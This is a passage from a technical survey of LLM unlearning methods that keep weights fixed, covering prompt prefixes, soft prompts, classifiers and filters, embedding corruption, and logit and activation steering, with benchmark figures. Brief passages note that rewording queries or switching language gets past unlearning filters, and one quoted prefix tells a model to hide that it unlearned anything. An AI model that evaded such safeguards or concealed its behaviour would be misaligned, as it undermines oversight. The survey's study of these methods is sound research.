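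Li, Pan and colleagues suggest accepting some of the damage from unlearning dangerous knowledge and limiting who experiences it. A provider could serve the unlearned model to the public and give vetted virologists and security professionals access to the original. This would protect their work, but the provider would have to verify who they are and keep running the hazardous model.

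## Prompts and filters that leave the weights unchanged

An operator can wrap a model in prompts or filters that change its input or output. Thaker and colleagues set the baseline for this approach in 2024 by testing very simple prompts and filters on benchmarks previously used mostly for fine-tuning. Several of these wrappers suppressed the target content about as well as fine-tuning did. Some also seriously damaged performance on unrelated tasks, even though the weights were unchanged.

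### Instruction prefixes

The simplest wrapper is an instruction that the operator places before every question. For Harry Potter, Thaker and colleagues told the model to answer as if it had never known the books, and added, "Don't tell anyone that you unlearned anything." They asked 300 questions from a benchmark by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, in which GPT-4 rates each reply from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books. The instruction halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score. It worked better on Llama-2-13B and best on GPT-4, probably because more capable models follow instructions more reliably.

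The 7B model sometimes feigned ignorance poorly. Asked which potion lets the drinker take on someone else's appearance, it wrote that it had never heard of such a thing and then named Polyjuice Potion. On TOFU, a one-line prefix did not change the replies. The model in that test had just learned the answers by fine-tuning and usually repeated them word for word, which may have made it less responsive to instructions.

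The Harry Potter prefix also lowered accuracy on some tests unrelated to Harry Potter. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to an everyday scene, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 0.577 to 0.189, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among the four endings. Accuracy on ARC-easy, an easy science exam, fell from 0.744 to 0.639, while scores on two other tests hardly changed. The model's weights were the same, so it still had the common sense that HellaSwag tests but did not use it there with the prefix in place. Thaker and colleagues suspect that the model is very sensitive to how a question is worded.

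Prompts can lower general performance in larger models too. Liu and colleagues used a prefix that told models to know nothing about a subject and to answer questions on it incorrectly. It had little effect on Zephyr-7B. On Yi-34B, it cut accuracy on WMDP's hazardous biology questions from 76.2% to 43.0%, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 72.8% to 61.0%. Both drops were smaller on DeepSeek-V2, which has 236 billion weights (76.5% to 54.4% on biology, 74.7% to 71.2% on MMLU).

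### In-context unlearning

A prompt can also contain examples. Language models pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, and Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, use this to counteract individual training examples. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model to label film reviews as positive or negative, and one reviewer asks it to delete a review. Their method, ICUL, builds the prompt in three steps:

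1. Put the deleted review at the top with a wrong label.
2. Add two to six other reviews with their correct labels.
3. Add the new review that the model should classify.

The wrong label lowers the model's confidence on the deleted review towards what it would have been if the model had never trained on that review. The correctly labelled examples keep the confidence from falling too far. With only two of them, the model overcorrected, and a membership inference attack worked better than before unlearning. Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that keeping the correct label on the deleted review, or changing the label of a random review instead, left the model further from one that had never seen the deleted review.

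The side effects depend on the task. In sentiment classification, accuracy stayed fairly steady as the number of deletions rose from 1 to 20. On SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 68.7% with five deletions and from 72.2% to 60.3% with ten. With ten deletions, the share of deleted examples that an attacker could detect at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from about 2.5% to 1.4%. Guessing would detect 1%, so there was little leakage to remove, and a 12-point loss in accuracy is large for such a small reduction.

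It is uncertain how well ICUL would work on current chatbots. Its tests used Bloom and Llama-2 models fine-tuned as classifiers. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that instruction-tuned models, the usual basis for chatbots, could not follow wrong labels in the prompt on any of its datasets. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested small models with swapped sentiment labels and concludes in its subtitle that they "cannot flip their labels". However, these studies tested whether a model will apply the swapped labels to new inputs. ICUL only needs to lower the model's confidence on the deleted example, and would do harm if the swap spread to other examples.

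### Learned soft prompts

In SPUL, which Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024), in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, introduced, training finds the prompt. The soft prompt is a run of typically 30 embeddings before the user's text, and training adjusts it to lower a loss with three terms:

loss = L_forget + α·L_retain + β·L_KL.

L_forget trains the soft prompt to make the model answer examples in the forget set with a generic word such as "neutral" or "unknown". L_retain rewards correct answers on the retain set. L_KL keeps the model's probabilities on the retain set close to those without the soft prompt, and α and β scale L_retain and L_KL.

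For film reviews, the forget set was the reviews that mention certain people. Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 16.1% on new reviews of this kind, but only from 95.6% to 94.9% on other new reviews. The method worked less well on longer restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, where accuracy fell from 98.8% to 60.2% on the type to be forgotten and from 98.4% to 89.6% on the rest. The soft prompt precedes every query, so a badly fitted one can affect every output.

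SPUL also overshoots the retrained reference. On hazardous biology questions with four options, accuracy on the forget set fell to 5.4%, below the 26.8% the model scored before training on them. The model was probably answering with one of the generic words instead of choosing an option, which a model that had never seen the questions would not be expected to do.

### Input and output filters

A filter checks the question or the draft reply and intervenes only if the check is positive, for example with a fixed refusal. ALU, a more elaborate design that Qiu and colleagues describe, uses four language-model agents to draft, check and rewrite the reply in turn, so every answer requires several model calls.

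Thaker and colleagues tried four output filters on TOFU. Two used a language model, either GPT-4 or an untrained Llama-2-7B, to check whether the reply contained information about any of the listed authors. A third added a small trainable classifier to Llama-2-7B, and the fourth searched for the authors' names. Each cell gives the percentage of forget questions refused, then the percentage of retain questions answered correctly.

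| Filter | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a question | 95.0 / 99.8 | 97.5 / 99.6 | 92.2 / 99.5 |
| Untrained Llama-2-7B with a question | 82.5 / 75.3 | 99.5 / 9.9 | 92.5 / 21.2 |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier | 97 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 97 / 93 |
| Name search | 100 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 92 / 100 |

The untrained Llama filter refused nearly every question on the 5% split. It blocked 99.5% of the forget questions, but only 9.9% of the retain questions were answered correctly. Training the classifier on a single workstation graphics card fixed most of this over-refusal.

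TOFU is an easy test for filters because almost every question names exactly one author. A search for names does well, but it would miss a question that identifies someone only by a book title. GPT-4 also wrote the invented biographies, which may have helped it recognize them. Thaker and colleagues point out that a hospital that wants to protect patient records could hardly send them to an outside model for checking.

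For WMDP, the filter had to check the questions, because the answers are single letters that reveal nothing about the subject. Llama-2-7B first judged whether a question concerned a topic such as biology or computer science, and if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If it would not, the main model was prompted to give a random wrong answer. Accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 47.5% with the filter, and to 31.2% with RMU. But accuracy stayed higher with the filter than with RMU in virology (48.2% versus 25.9%) and computer security (64% versus 45%). The filter lowered the MT-Bench conversation grade from 7.33 to 6.48, while RMU lowered it to 7.10.

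A trained classifier lowered biology accuracy much further, to 31.7% on questions it had not trained on, and left virology accuracy at 49.4%. However, Thaker and colleagues had trained it on the other half of the same exam questions. When they trained it on WMDP's technical papers instead, it could not recognize the questions at all. A filter therefore needs training examples that resemble what users will type.

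### Embedding-corrupted prompts

Refusals make a poor match for a retrained reference, which would usually attempt an answer. Liu and colleagues designed ECO to avoid them. A small classifier estimates the probability p that a prompt concerns the forget set, and the operator chooses a threshold τ. With e for the prompt's embeddings, the main model receives

e, if p < τ,

Corrupt(e; σ), if p ≥ τ.

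The corruption may add random noise of strength σ or set some values to zero, so the model answers from a degraded version of the question. Changing only the first number in each token's embedding was enough.

On TOFU, the version of ECO that sets values to zero reached a forget quality near 1 on all three splits with no loss of model utility. With ECO, Zephyr-7B scored 24.7% on WMDP's biology questions, about the level of guessing, and its MMLU score stayed at 58.9%. A noise strength tuned on Zephyr also worked on much larger models. ECO matched the reference model less closely in free text. When continuing passages from a Harry Potter novel, the reference model was very repetitive, with only 18% of its tokens distinct, compared with 51% for ECO.

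ECO affects only the prompts its classifier flags, so its side effects depend on the classifier's mistakes. An early version of the classifier relied on the subject line above each exam question rather than the question itself. Thaker and colleagues spotted the problem, and Liu and colleagues retrained the classifier without that line. Another classifier, meant to block law questions, wrongly flagged 8 of 108 questions on jurisprudence, a neighbouring subject.

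Setting a classifier's threshold to catch more hazardous questions also makes it flag more harmless ones. Liu and colleagues trained a WMDP classifier on only 100 biology, 100 cybersecurity and two chemistry questions. With an ordinary threshold, it missed 27.2% of the hazardous questions and wrongly flagged 0.3% of questions from a broad set of unrelated tests. A more cautious rule, which treats uncertain cases as hazardous, cut the misses to 12.5% but raised the false alarms to 8.4%.

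### False positives in everyday traffic

A filter with low error rates on a benchmark can still make many mistakes when few users ask about the forgotten topic. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 queries, 0.1% of them about that topic. Its filter catches 97% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, rates similar to those of the trained classifier on TOFU's smallest split. The filter would correctly block 970 queries and wrongly block 9,990.

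- Of the 1,000 target queries, it stops 970 and misses 30.
- Of the 999,000 harmless queries, it blocks 9,990.

About 91% of the blocked queries are therefore harmless. A false-positive rate of 7%, which would match the same classifier's 93% on the largest split, would block 69,930 harmless queries. This is less visible in benchmarks because forget questions make up a much larger share of their queries than they would in ordinary use.

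The consequences of a mistaken positive check depend on how the system responds. Someone who gets a refusal knows that the answer is missing and can look elsewhere. With ECO or an instruction to answer wrongly, they may receive a plausible falsehood without warning. For a medical or legal service, 9,990 such answers would be much worse than 9,990 refusals.

The count of 30 missed queries also underestimates the leakage if users can reword a query and try again. If each rewording had an independent 3% chance of getting through, a user who tried ten would have a probability of 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%, of succeeding at least once.

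### Newer models, other languages and agents

Simple filters remain unreliable even with better models. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) reran a version of Thaker and colleagues' prompted filter on newer models. With Qwen3-14B, it refused only 47.0% of WMDP's biology questions, yet it also refused 28.4% of MMLU questions. With Llama-3-8B, the figures were 39.5% and 14.5%.

ICCU sorts the forget set into clusters of similar texts and has a language model write a short refusal rule for each. One rule covers requests for instructions on making hazardous chemical or biological agents. The system compares each query's embedding with the cluster centres and lets the query through if it is far from all of them. Otherwise, a language model reads the rules for the nearest clusters and decides whether to refuse. On Qwen3-14B, ICCU refused 96.0% of the WMDP biology questions and 3.3% of MMLU questions.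 It appears to have built its rules from the same WMDP questions it was tested on, so it might do less well on new ones.

Changing the language of the questions exposed a larger weakness. On TOFU's 10% split, Pan and Wang found that a trained classifier in the style of Thaker and colleagues refused every forget question in English, but only 49.2% in French, 11.5% in Portuguese and 11.3% in Russian. ICCU stayed above 92% in all four languages because it compares queries using a multilingual embedding model. In Russian, however, it also refused 4.9% of the retain questions, up from 0.6% in English. *CAP* (2026) criticizes prompt and classifier methods more broadly, arguing that they generalize poorly and depend on the classifier's accuracy.

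Agents, models that work in steps and call tools such as databases, have more places to filter. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked six of these places, including the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and the results that come back. In one case, the agent had to look up an invented person's date of birth. A filter removed the date from the final answer but left it in the database result, where a user who could see the agent's working would have found it.

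ECO's approach of corrupting the input worked better when the agent's model had learned the secret in training. Yu and colleagues compute a score by multiplying three factors, each between 0 and 1, that measure how little of the secret leaks, how little the retain set changes, and how well the agent keeps working. Corrupting the input scored 0.91 on Mistral-7B and 0.92 on Qwen3.5-9B. It happens before the model starts to reason, so the secret has fewer chances to appear at later steps.

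### Growing lists of deletions

Most wrappers become slower or less accurate as people request more deletions. ICUL must include every deleted example in every prompt. If an example takes 50 tokens, 20 deletions add 1,000 tokens to each query, and 2,000 would add 100,000. Pawelczyk and colleagues consider large deletion requests infeasible with ICUL's current design. A name search can easily handle a long list, but a language model that must check a reply against the whole list may not, as happened with the untrained Llama filter. SPUL's prompt can stay the same length, but the operator must retrain it for each new request.

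False positives accumulate when each unlearning request has its own filter. If each filter independently blocked 1% of harmless queries, 20 filters would block 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, of them, and 100 filters would block about 63%. Real filters for similar requests would often block the same harmless queries, so the total might be lower.

ICCU limits this growth by reading only the few rules closest to the query. In tests with 20 successive requests on TOFU, Pan and Wang found that refusals for earlier requests barely changed as the list grew, and that wrongful refusals stayed low, though 20 requests are very few for a service with millions of users. ICCU finds the closest rules by comparing embeddings. Without this step, the language model had to read rules for every query, which raised the time to check an MMLU question on Llama-3-8B from 45 to 139 milliseconds and wrongful refusals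 on MMLU from 3.1% to 27.4%.

### What a refusal gives away

A refusal that hides information can also reveal that someone wanted it hidden. If a chatbot answers or guesses when asked about most obscure novelists but refuses to discuss one, a user can infer that this novelist asked for deletion. A model retrained without data about that novelist would treat the name like any other unfamiliar one.

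Suppose one name in 1,000 is on the deletion list and the filter has the same rates as in the earlier example. One refusal raises the chance that a given name is on the list from 0.1% to only about 9%, because most refusals are mistakes. If the filter also refuses a different question about the same person, and its errors are independent, the chance rises to about 90%.

Wrong answers can also reveal the correct one. If a model always picks a random wrong option on a multiple-choice question, a user who asks often enough will see every option except the right one. To prevent this, the wrapped model must answer correctly about as often as a model that never learned the material.

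There are still good reasons to refuse. Thaker and colleagues note that fine-tuned models were more likely to invent answers, which is dangerous where people rely on them, whereas a filter can send an honest fixed reply. Whether refusal is the better choice depends on the unlearning request. Refusing to explain how to grow a pathogen reveals little because everyone expects it, but refusing to discuss a private person may reveal what the request was meant to conceal. Refusals also make forgetting harder to measure. Yu and colleagues object that testing only the final answer cannot distinguish a model without the secret from one that declines to state it.

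### Undoing the side effects

Damage from a wrapper lasts only as long as the wrapper is in use. If the operator deletes the Harry Potter prefix, Llama-2-7B's HellaSwag score returns to 0.577, because the weights never changed. A developer who has damaged a model by fine-tuning can also restore a saved copy of the old weights, but this reverses every deletion made since the copy was saved.

With separate rules, the operator can undo one deletion and keep the rest. Pan and Wang tested this on Llama-3-8B by switching sets of rules on and off. With rules for biology, cybersecurity and chemistry all active, ICCU wrongly refused 3.1% of MMLU questions. Without the cybersecurity rules, this fell to 1.9%, and refusals of hazardous biology and chemistry questions stayed about the same (97.4% and 94.1%). An operator can therefore trace a side effect to a particular deletion request and narrow or remove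 the rule that causes it. SPUL does not allow this because it uses a single soft prompt for the whole forget set.

The same property makes the suppression itself easy to undo, even by accident, if a careless engineer calls the model directly from another product.

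## Steering the model while it generates text

An operator who can read a model's logits can intervene at every token, which allows finer corrections than intervening only in the prompt or the finished reply. If a user asks about two novelists and only one is in the forget set, a filter has to pass or block the whole reply, while steering can change the words about that novelist and leave the rest alone. Most steering methods get their corrections from small auxiliary models that run alongside the main one.

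### Logit adjustment

Anyone who knew how the main model's logits differ from those of the retrained reference could subtract the difference and obtain the reference's output. The reference normally doesn't exist, but a small pair of models, one trained with the forget set and one without it, is cheap to make. Divergence Decoding, the method of Merchant and Levy, assumes that the small pair differs in roughly the way the large pair would. With P for the main model, p for the auxiliary that saw the forget set and q for the one that did not, it computes at every step

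new logits = ℓ_P + α·(ℓ_q − ℓ_p),

where ℓ is a model's list of logits and α sets the strength.

Suppose the model is naming the genre that Carmen Montenegro, the invented novelist, writes in, and has three possible next tokens. Its logits are 4 for "historical", 3 for "romance" and 1 for "crime". The auxiliary difference ℓ_q − ℓ_p is −2 for "historical" and 0 for the other two. Adding 1.5 times this difference (α = 1.5) gives new logits of 1, 3 and 1. The probability of "historical" falls from about 0.71 to 0.11, while "romance" rises from 0.26 to 0.79 and "crime" from 0.04 to 0.11. The odds between "romance" and "crime" stay the same because neither logit changed.

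Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the same rule reads

new probability of a token ∝ P(token) · [q(token) / p(token)]^α.

Merchant and Levy interpret this as a product of experts, Geoffrey Hinton's framework for multiplying several models' probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to one. P contributes general ability, and the ratio contributes the effect of the forget set. In the example, the ratio for "historical" is e^(−2), or about 0.14, relative to the other tokens. Raising it to the power 1.5 gives 0.05, so the token keeps a twentieth of its probability before rescaling. Where the auxiliaries agree, the ratio is close to 1 and P's prediction barely changes, so text on other subjects should be mostly unaffected.

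### When the correction is exact

*UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) used the same formula about a year before Divergence Decoding, under the name contrastive decoding. It also proves that if the auxiliary difference is always m times the difference between the main model and its retrained reference, then α = 1/m recovers the reference exactly.

In practice the proportion varies from token to token. If it ranges from 0.5 to 0.8, the best α for a given token lies between 1.25 and 2, so no single value suits every token. With α = 1.5, a token with a proportion of 0.5 gets 75% of the required correction, and a token with a proportion of 0.8 gets 120%.

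Merchant and Levy's tests on TOFU are consistent with this. The steered model came closest to the reference on privacy at α = 1.4 with one-billion-weight auxiliaries and at α = 1.2 with three-billion-weight ones. The larger auxiliaries probably reproduce more of the main model's difference and so need less amplification. Merchant and Levy also tried minimal auxiliaries, tables that predict each token from the two before it. These suppressed some word-for-word copying of news articles but failed almost entirely on TOFU, where the questions seldom repeat the training text.

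### Blocking tokens by rank

A second version of Divergence Decoding finds the k tokens that p favours most relative to q at each step and sets their logits to minus infinity, regardless of the size of the difference, so the model cannot choose them. With k = 1 in the example, the model can no longer choose "historical", even though the reference sometimes would, and the probabilities of "romance" and "crime" become 0.88 and 0.12.

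This version blocks k tokens at every step, whatever the subject. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, most of the blocked ones would never have been generated anyway, but blocking more does more harm. On TOFU, utility relative to the original model fell from 0.95 at k = 20 to 0.71 at k = 1,000.

Infinite logits also make it impossible to compute sensible privacy scores, because the loss on blocked text is infinite. For the evaluation, Merchant and Levy therefore gave the blocked tokens the kth largest of the original logits. The privacy scores for rank-based steering were measured on this gentler method, not on one that blocks tokens outright.

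### Other ways to train the auxiliaries

Divergence Decoding trains its auxiliary models separately, then combines them with the main model. In *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead train one auxiliary model while it is combined with the main model. Their method, δ-Unlearning, starts with two identical copies of a small model, so the difference between their outputs is zero. It then freezes one copy and trains the other, computing the loss on the combined output of all three models. The trained copy learns a correction that changes the main model's answers in the desired way. Ren and colleagues point out that both copies must share the main model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

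This training can use any of the usual unlearning losses, including gradient ascent and gradient difference. Unlike Divergence Decoding, this approach doesn't require the operator to keep the forget set or a model trained to reproduce it. However, gradient ascent still has no natural stopping point when it trains a small model instead of the main one.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, avoid this problem by turning the training goals around. Their method, ULD, uses a single auxiliary. It learns the forget set in the ordinary way, and on the retain set it learns to give every token the same probability. Its logits are then subtracted from the main model's:

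new logits = ℓ_P − α·ℓ_a.

On retained subjects, the auxiliary's logits should all be equal, so subtracting them from the main model's logits leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Both training goals also have a natural end point. The auxiliary consists of the first 8 of the main model's 32 layers plus an adapter with fewer than 20 million trainable weights.

Subtracting the auxiliary model's logits can promote absurd tokens. Suppose a sensible token has a logit of 4 in both models, and an absurd one has −6 in the main model and −12 in the auxiliary. With α = 0.75, the sensible token ends up at 4 − 3 = 1 and the absurd one at −6 + 9 = 3. Ji and colleagues therefore exclude tokens that are far less likely under the main model than its top token, using a filter from earlier work on contrastive decoding.

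ULD also depends on how its training data are prepared. GPT-3.5 paraphrased the forget set and wrote false answers to its questions. The auxiliary learned the paraphrases and learned to neither favor nor disfavor the false answers. With neither addition, forget quality on TOFU's 10% split was 10⁻⁷, and with both it was 0.52. Leaving out only the false answers barely affected forget quality but lowered overlap with the correct answers on the retain set from 86% to 72%. The false answers seem to stop the auxiliary from suppressing everything phrased like a forget-set answer.

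The forget set and the retain set can also support the same answer. If a forgotten author and several retained ones all write crime fiction, an auxiliary trained on the forgotten author may lower the probability of "crime" for all of them. EASE, the method in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, subtracts one auxiliary for the forget set and its surroundings and adds back another, trained on the retained examples most similar to the forget set. In one TOFU test, utility was 0.73 when the second auxiliary was trained on the 40 most similar examples and 0.26 when it was trained on 40 random ones.

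The same work tested EASE on 232 questions that each asked about one forgotten and one retained author. Word overlap with the forgotten answers fell from 0.37 to 0.25, while overlap with the retained answers stayed at about 0.26. This suggests that token-level steering can treat parts of one reply differently. But the retrained reference model's overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.28, so EASE suppressed the forgotten answers slightly too much.

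### Steering too strongly

If α is too large, the steered model produces the right answer less often than a reference model that never learned it. With α = 3 in the three-token example, the logit for "historical" becomes −2 and its probability 0.006. If the reference model would produce "historical" one time in ten, the steered model produces it about 17 times less often.

The usual measure of damage gives little warning of this. In Merchant and Levy's tests with one-billion-weight auxiliaries, the privacy score, which is high when the forget set looks about as familiar as it does to the reference, changed as follows:

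| α | Forgetting score | Privacy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 1.4 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 4.0 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Retrained reference | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

At α = 2, the model had already forgotten more than the retrained reference and lost much of its privacy score, but its utility had hardly changed. An operator who raised α until utility began to fall would therefore stop too late, and it is hard to find the right value without a retrained reference.

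Even stronger steering can make the text incoherent. Huang and colleagues trained δ-Unlearning at α = 1 and then varied α when running the model. When asked about an invented author whose genre was geology, the model still answered correctly at 0.2 and 0.5. At 1 it fluently answered mythology instead, and at 2 and 5 its sentences no longer made sense. At 5, word overlap with the forgotten answers was below 10%, compared with 38.9% for the retrained model, but performance on everything else was also poor.

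Overshooting may be acceptable when a model unlearns weapons instructions, but Merchant and Levy give a financial example where it isn't. An analyst has a model unlearn the 2008 crisis to test how it would have traded beforehand. If people at the time would reasonably have put the chance of a recession at 20%, an overcorrected model would put it lower, biasing the test in the opposite direction from knowing about the crisis.

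### Auxiliaries that differ in other ways

The difference between the two auxiliary models should reflect only the effect of the forget set, but it can also reflect anything else that differs between them, such as the amount of training. For this reason, Merchant and Levy trained their auxiliary models for TOFU differently from those for MUSE.

Steering can also fall short when the auxiliary model that should lack the target text was trained on it. Suriyakumar and colleagues left out MUSE's Harry Potter task because they had no version of Llama 2 that they could assume had not been trained on the books. If both auxiliaries were pretrained on a book, the difference between them understates how much the main model has to forget.

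Where no clean auxiliary is available, a model that has already unlearned the forget set by fine-tuning can take its place. This improved on the fine-tuned model alone when that model had been trained with NPO, but hardly helped when it had been trained with gradient ascent or gradient difference. With such substitutes, it often worked better to use a one-sided version of the formula, which lowers the logits of tokens that the forget-set auxiliary prefers and never raises any others. This version therefore ignores the substitute's less reliable preferences.

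The correction can also make the model more capable. On TOFU with Llama-2-70B, contrastive decoding reached a model utility of roughly 62%, compared with 45% for the retrained reference. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute the gain to contrastive decoding's general tendency to improve text. The auxiliary model trained on the retain set may also have improved answers on that set. In either case, the steered model differs from the reference for reasons unrelated to forgetting.

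Auxiliaries from another model family add translation errors because their vocabularies differ from the main model's. Merchant and Levy match each auxiliary token to the same text in the main vocabulary. If there is no exact match, they shorten the token until they find one and apply its correction to all compatible tokens. A correction for "histor" could then affect both "historical" and "historian". This worked well on MUSE, but on TOFU the overall score with linear steering fell from 0.78 to between 0.48 and 0.59, so developers can't assume that any small model will work.

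### GUARD

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, steer with a list of forbidden words instead of auxiliary logits. Their system works in three steps:

1. A small classifier decides from a question's activations in a language model whether it concerns the forget set.
2. If it does, the system finds the most similar answer in the forget set, and a language model picks out the key phrases. For a question about the job of an invented author's father, the phrase might be "civil engineer".
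3. The main model writes its reply by beam search, which keeps several partial replies (here seven) and extends the most promising ones. The system drops any extension that begins a forbidden phrase or ends in a word too close to one in meaning.

The model must then finish the sentence another way, perhaps by giving the father's job as teacher. The second step looks up answers in the forget set, so the operator has to keep those answers for as long as the system runs.

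GUARD can oversteer by forbidding too many words. On TOFU's 1% split, overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.39 when the system blocked only key phrases, close to the reference value of 0.41. When it blocked every word of the stored answer, overlap fell to 0.02. Forget quality, the benchmark's main test, was 0.16 in both cases and so did not reflect the difference.

On the 10% split, the classifier missed 1.0% of paraphrased questions and 4.3% of adversarially worded ones, and the lookup found the wrong answer for 9.3% of paraphrases. If these errors are independent, about 10% of paraphrased questions reach the model without the right words blocked. A second, slower comparison lowers this to about 5% and adds five to six milliseconds.

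False alarms were rare, at 0.33% of questions from four general benchmarks. They do less harm than a wrongful refusal, because the blocked words usually have nothing to do with the question. When the blocked words are relevant, for example in a question about engineering careers, the user gets a distorted answer without warning, as with ECO. Merchant and Levy consider it too coarse to classify a question and then disrupt the reply, since a small change in the classifier's score can switch the whole intervention on or off.

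### Steering internal activations

An operator with access to a model's activations can intervene before it computes any logits. The usual approach is to find a direction that represents a contrast, such as "love" versus "hate", by running the model on examples of both and subtracting one set's average activations from the other's. If v is this difference scaled to length one, the operator can replace a layer's activations h with

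h + c·v,

where c sets the strength and sign, or remove the direction completely with

h − (h·v)·v.

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along v = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). In unlearning, v might come from contrasting questions about the forget set with similar questions about people who don't appear in the model's training data. RMU trains the weights to produce a comparable shift, whereas activation steering applies the shift while the model runs, without changing the weights.

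The shift takes very little compute, only a few thousand additions per layer, but it can affect more than the target because different subjects share directions, as the damage from weight changes shows. In the example, a harmless subject with activations (0.6, 0.8) would lose the 0.6. A sparse autoencoder can supply narrower features to suppress, and a classifier can limit the intervention to certain prompts, although its mistakes then matter as they do in GUARD. An activation direction also doesn't indicate how likely each answer should be after unlearning. Two auxiliaries provide at least an estimate of this, while the operator of an activation method has to find c by trial and error.

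### Compute and latency

A model with N weights needs about 2N arithmetic operations per token. Two auxiliary models with n weights each add about 4n, so compute increases by a fraction of 2n/N. Two 1B auxiliary models therefore add 25% to the compute of an 8B model and just under 3% to that of a 70B model. Published tests have not always used small auxiliary models.

| Method | Models in the test | Approximate extra compute |
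|---|---|---|
| Divergence Decoding | Two 1B beside 8B | 25% |
| UCD | Two 7B beside 13B | 108% |
| UCD | Two 13B beside 70B | 37% |
| δ-Unlearning | Two 7B beside 13B | 108% |
| ULD | 8 of 32 layers beside 7B | 25% |

Merchant and Levy timed more than 1,200 combinations of models on machines with eight Nvidia H100 or B200 processors. Total processor time rose about as much as the formula predicts. Latency, the delay that a user notices, rose by less than 0.1% in most cases. It rose by 0.2 to 0.5% with main models that had fewer than 20 billion weights and the largest vocabulary (262,144 tokens).

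These results are compatible because the auxiliaries ran on separate processors in parallel with the main model. Most of the added delay came from bringing the three sets of logits together. The operator still has to pay for the extra processors. If a single processor ran the models in turn, the added delay for an 8B model with two 1B auxiliaries would be closer to 25%.

GUARD adds computation mainly for the questions it flags. Keeping seven partial replies for these can take up to seven times the usual computation for generating the answer. For other questions, the only extra step is running the classifier.

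### Distilling the steered model into new weights

An operator can avoid the running cost by distilling the steered model, as Merchant and Levy did. With the linear version of Divergence Decoding as the teacher, the student's loss on the forget set is

T² · KL(softmax(ℓ_student / T) ‖ softmax(ℓ_teacher / T)),

where softmax is the step that turns logits into probabilities. The temperature T, when above 1, flattens both distributions so that less likely tokens count for more. UNDIAL also trains a model on adjusted logits, but it lowers the logit of one known token by a fixed amount. Here the auxiliaries set the correction for every token in the vocabulary.

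Whether distillation saves compute depends on how much the model will run. Steering costs an extra 4n operations for every token processed. Distillation costs about (6N + 4n) operations for every token of the forget set in each of e passes. If the forget set has d tokens, distillation becomes cheaper after

e·d·(3N/2n + 1)

tokens of use. For an 8B model, 1B auxiliaries, ten passes and a forget set of one million tokens, this comes to 130 million tokens. A popular chatbot would pass that quickly, but a one-off financial study might never reach it. The estimate covers a single training run, and finding a good temperature and learning rate takes several. On MUSE, good settings were harder to find than on TOFU.

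Distillation changes the model's weights, so the operator can then delete both auxiliaries, including the one that learned the forget set, and publish the new weights without them. However, the operator can no longer switch off the correction, and training can again damage other knowledge. On TOFU, utility was 1.00 with linear steering and 0.95 after distillation.

Merchant and Levy also examined which weights distillation would change. They calculated the gradients without updating the model and found the largest ones in the middle layers, where earlier research suggests models often store facts. They conclude that distillation does more than patch the last layers. But the gradients only show where training would begin to act, so they can't establish that the facts are gone when it ends.

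## Comparisons of the two kinds of method on the same tests

Most of the results so far come from developers testing their own method. A fair comparison needs both kinds of method tested on one model, with the same forget set and the same scores. Two studies from 2026 do this on TOFU, but they have no weight-preserving method in common. Fine-tuning clearly beats prompts in one study, and a steering method clearly beats fine-tuning in the other. The difference in methods may explain part of this apparent disagreement, and much of the rest comes from how researchers set up and score the tests.

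### Prompts against fine-tuning

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 200 invented authors and applied six methods to that model. NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU change the weights, while SPUL and ICUL work through the prompt. The table gives the results for ordinary, non-hostile questions.

| Method | Forget quality, 1% | Forget quality, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Model utility, 1% | Model utility, 5% | Model utility, 10% |
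|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.494 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.529 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.484 | 0.492 | 0.495 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 0.495 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.230 | 0.228 |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.445 |

The weight-changing methods pass the 0.05 threshold on every split, while both prompt methods fail on the largest. Gupta and colleagues don't give the untouched model's utility, but other tests of the same base model measured it at 0.58 to 0.63. All six methods therefore probably reduced utility, and SPUL lost more than half of it. On the 10% split, SPUL's accuracy was 59.5% on the forget set and about 61% on the retain set, so the soft prompt seems to have disrupted answers about all the authors to a similar degree.

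A low forget quality doesn't necessarily mean the model still favours the right answers. On the 10% split, ICUL and AltPO had the same average truth ratio, 0.718, but their forget qualities were 0.006 and 0.994, so ICUL's ratios must be spread differently from the reference's. ICUL's model can therefore be distinguished from a retrained one, so it fails the formal definition of unlearning, but it may reveal no more about the authors than AltPO's does.

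### How much of the fall is statistical

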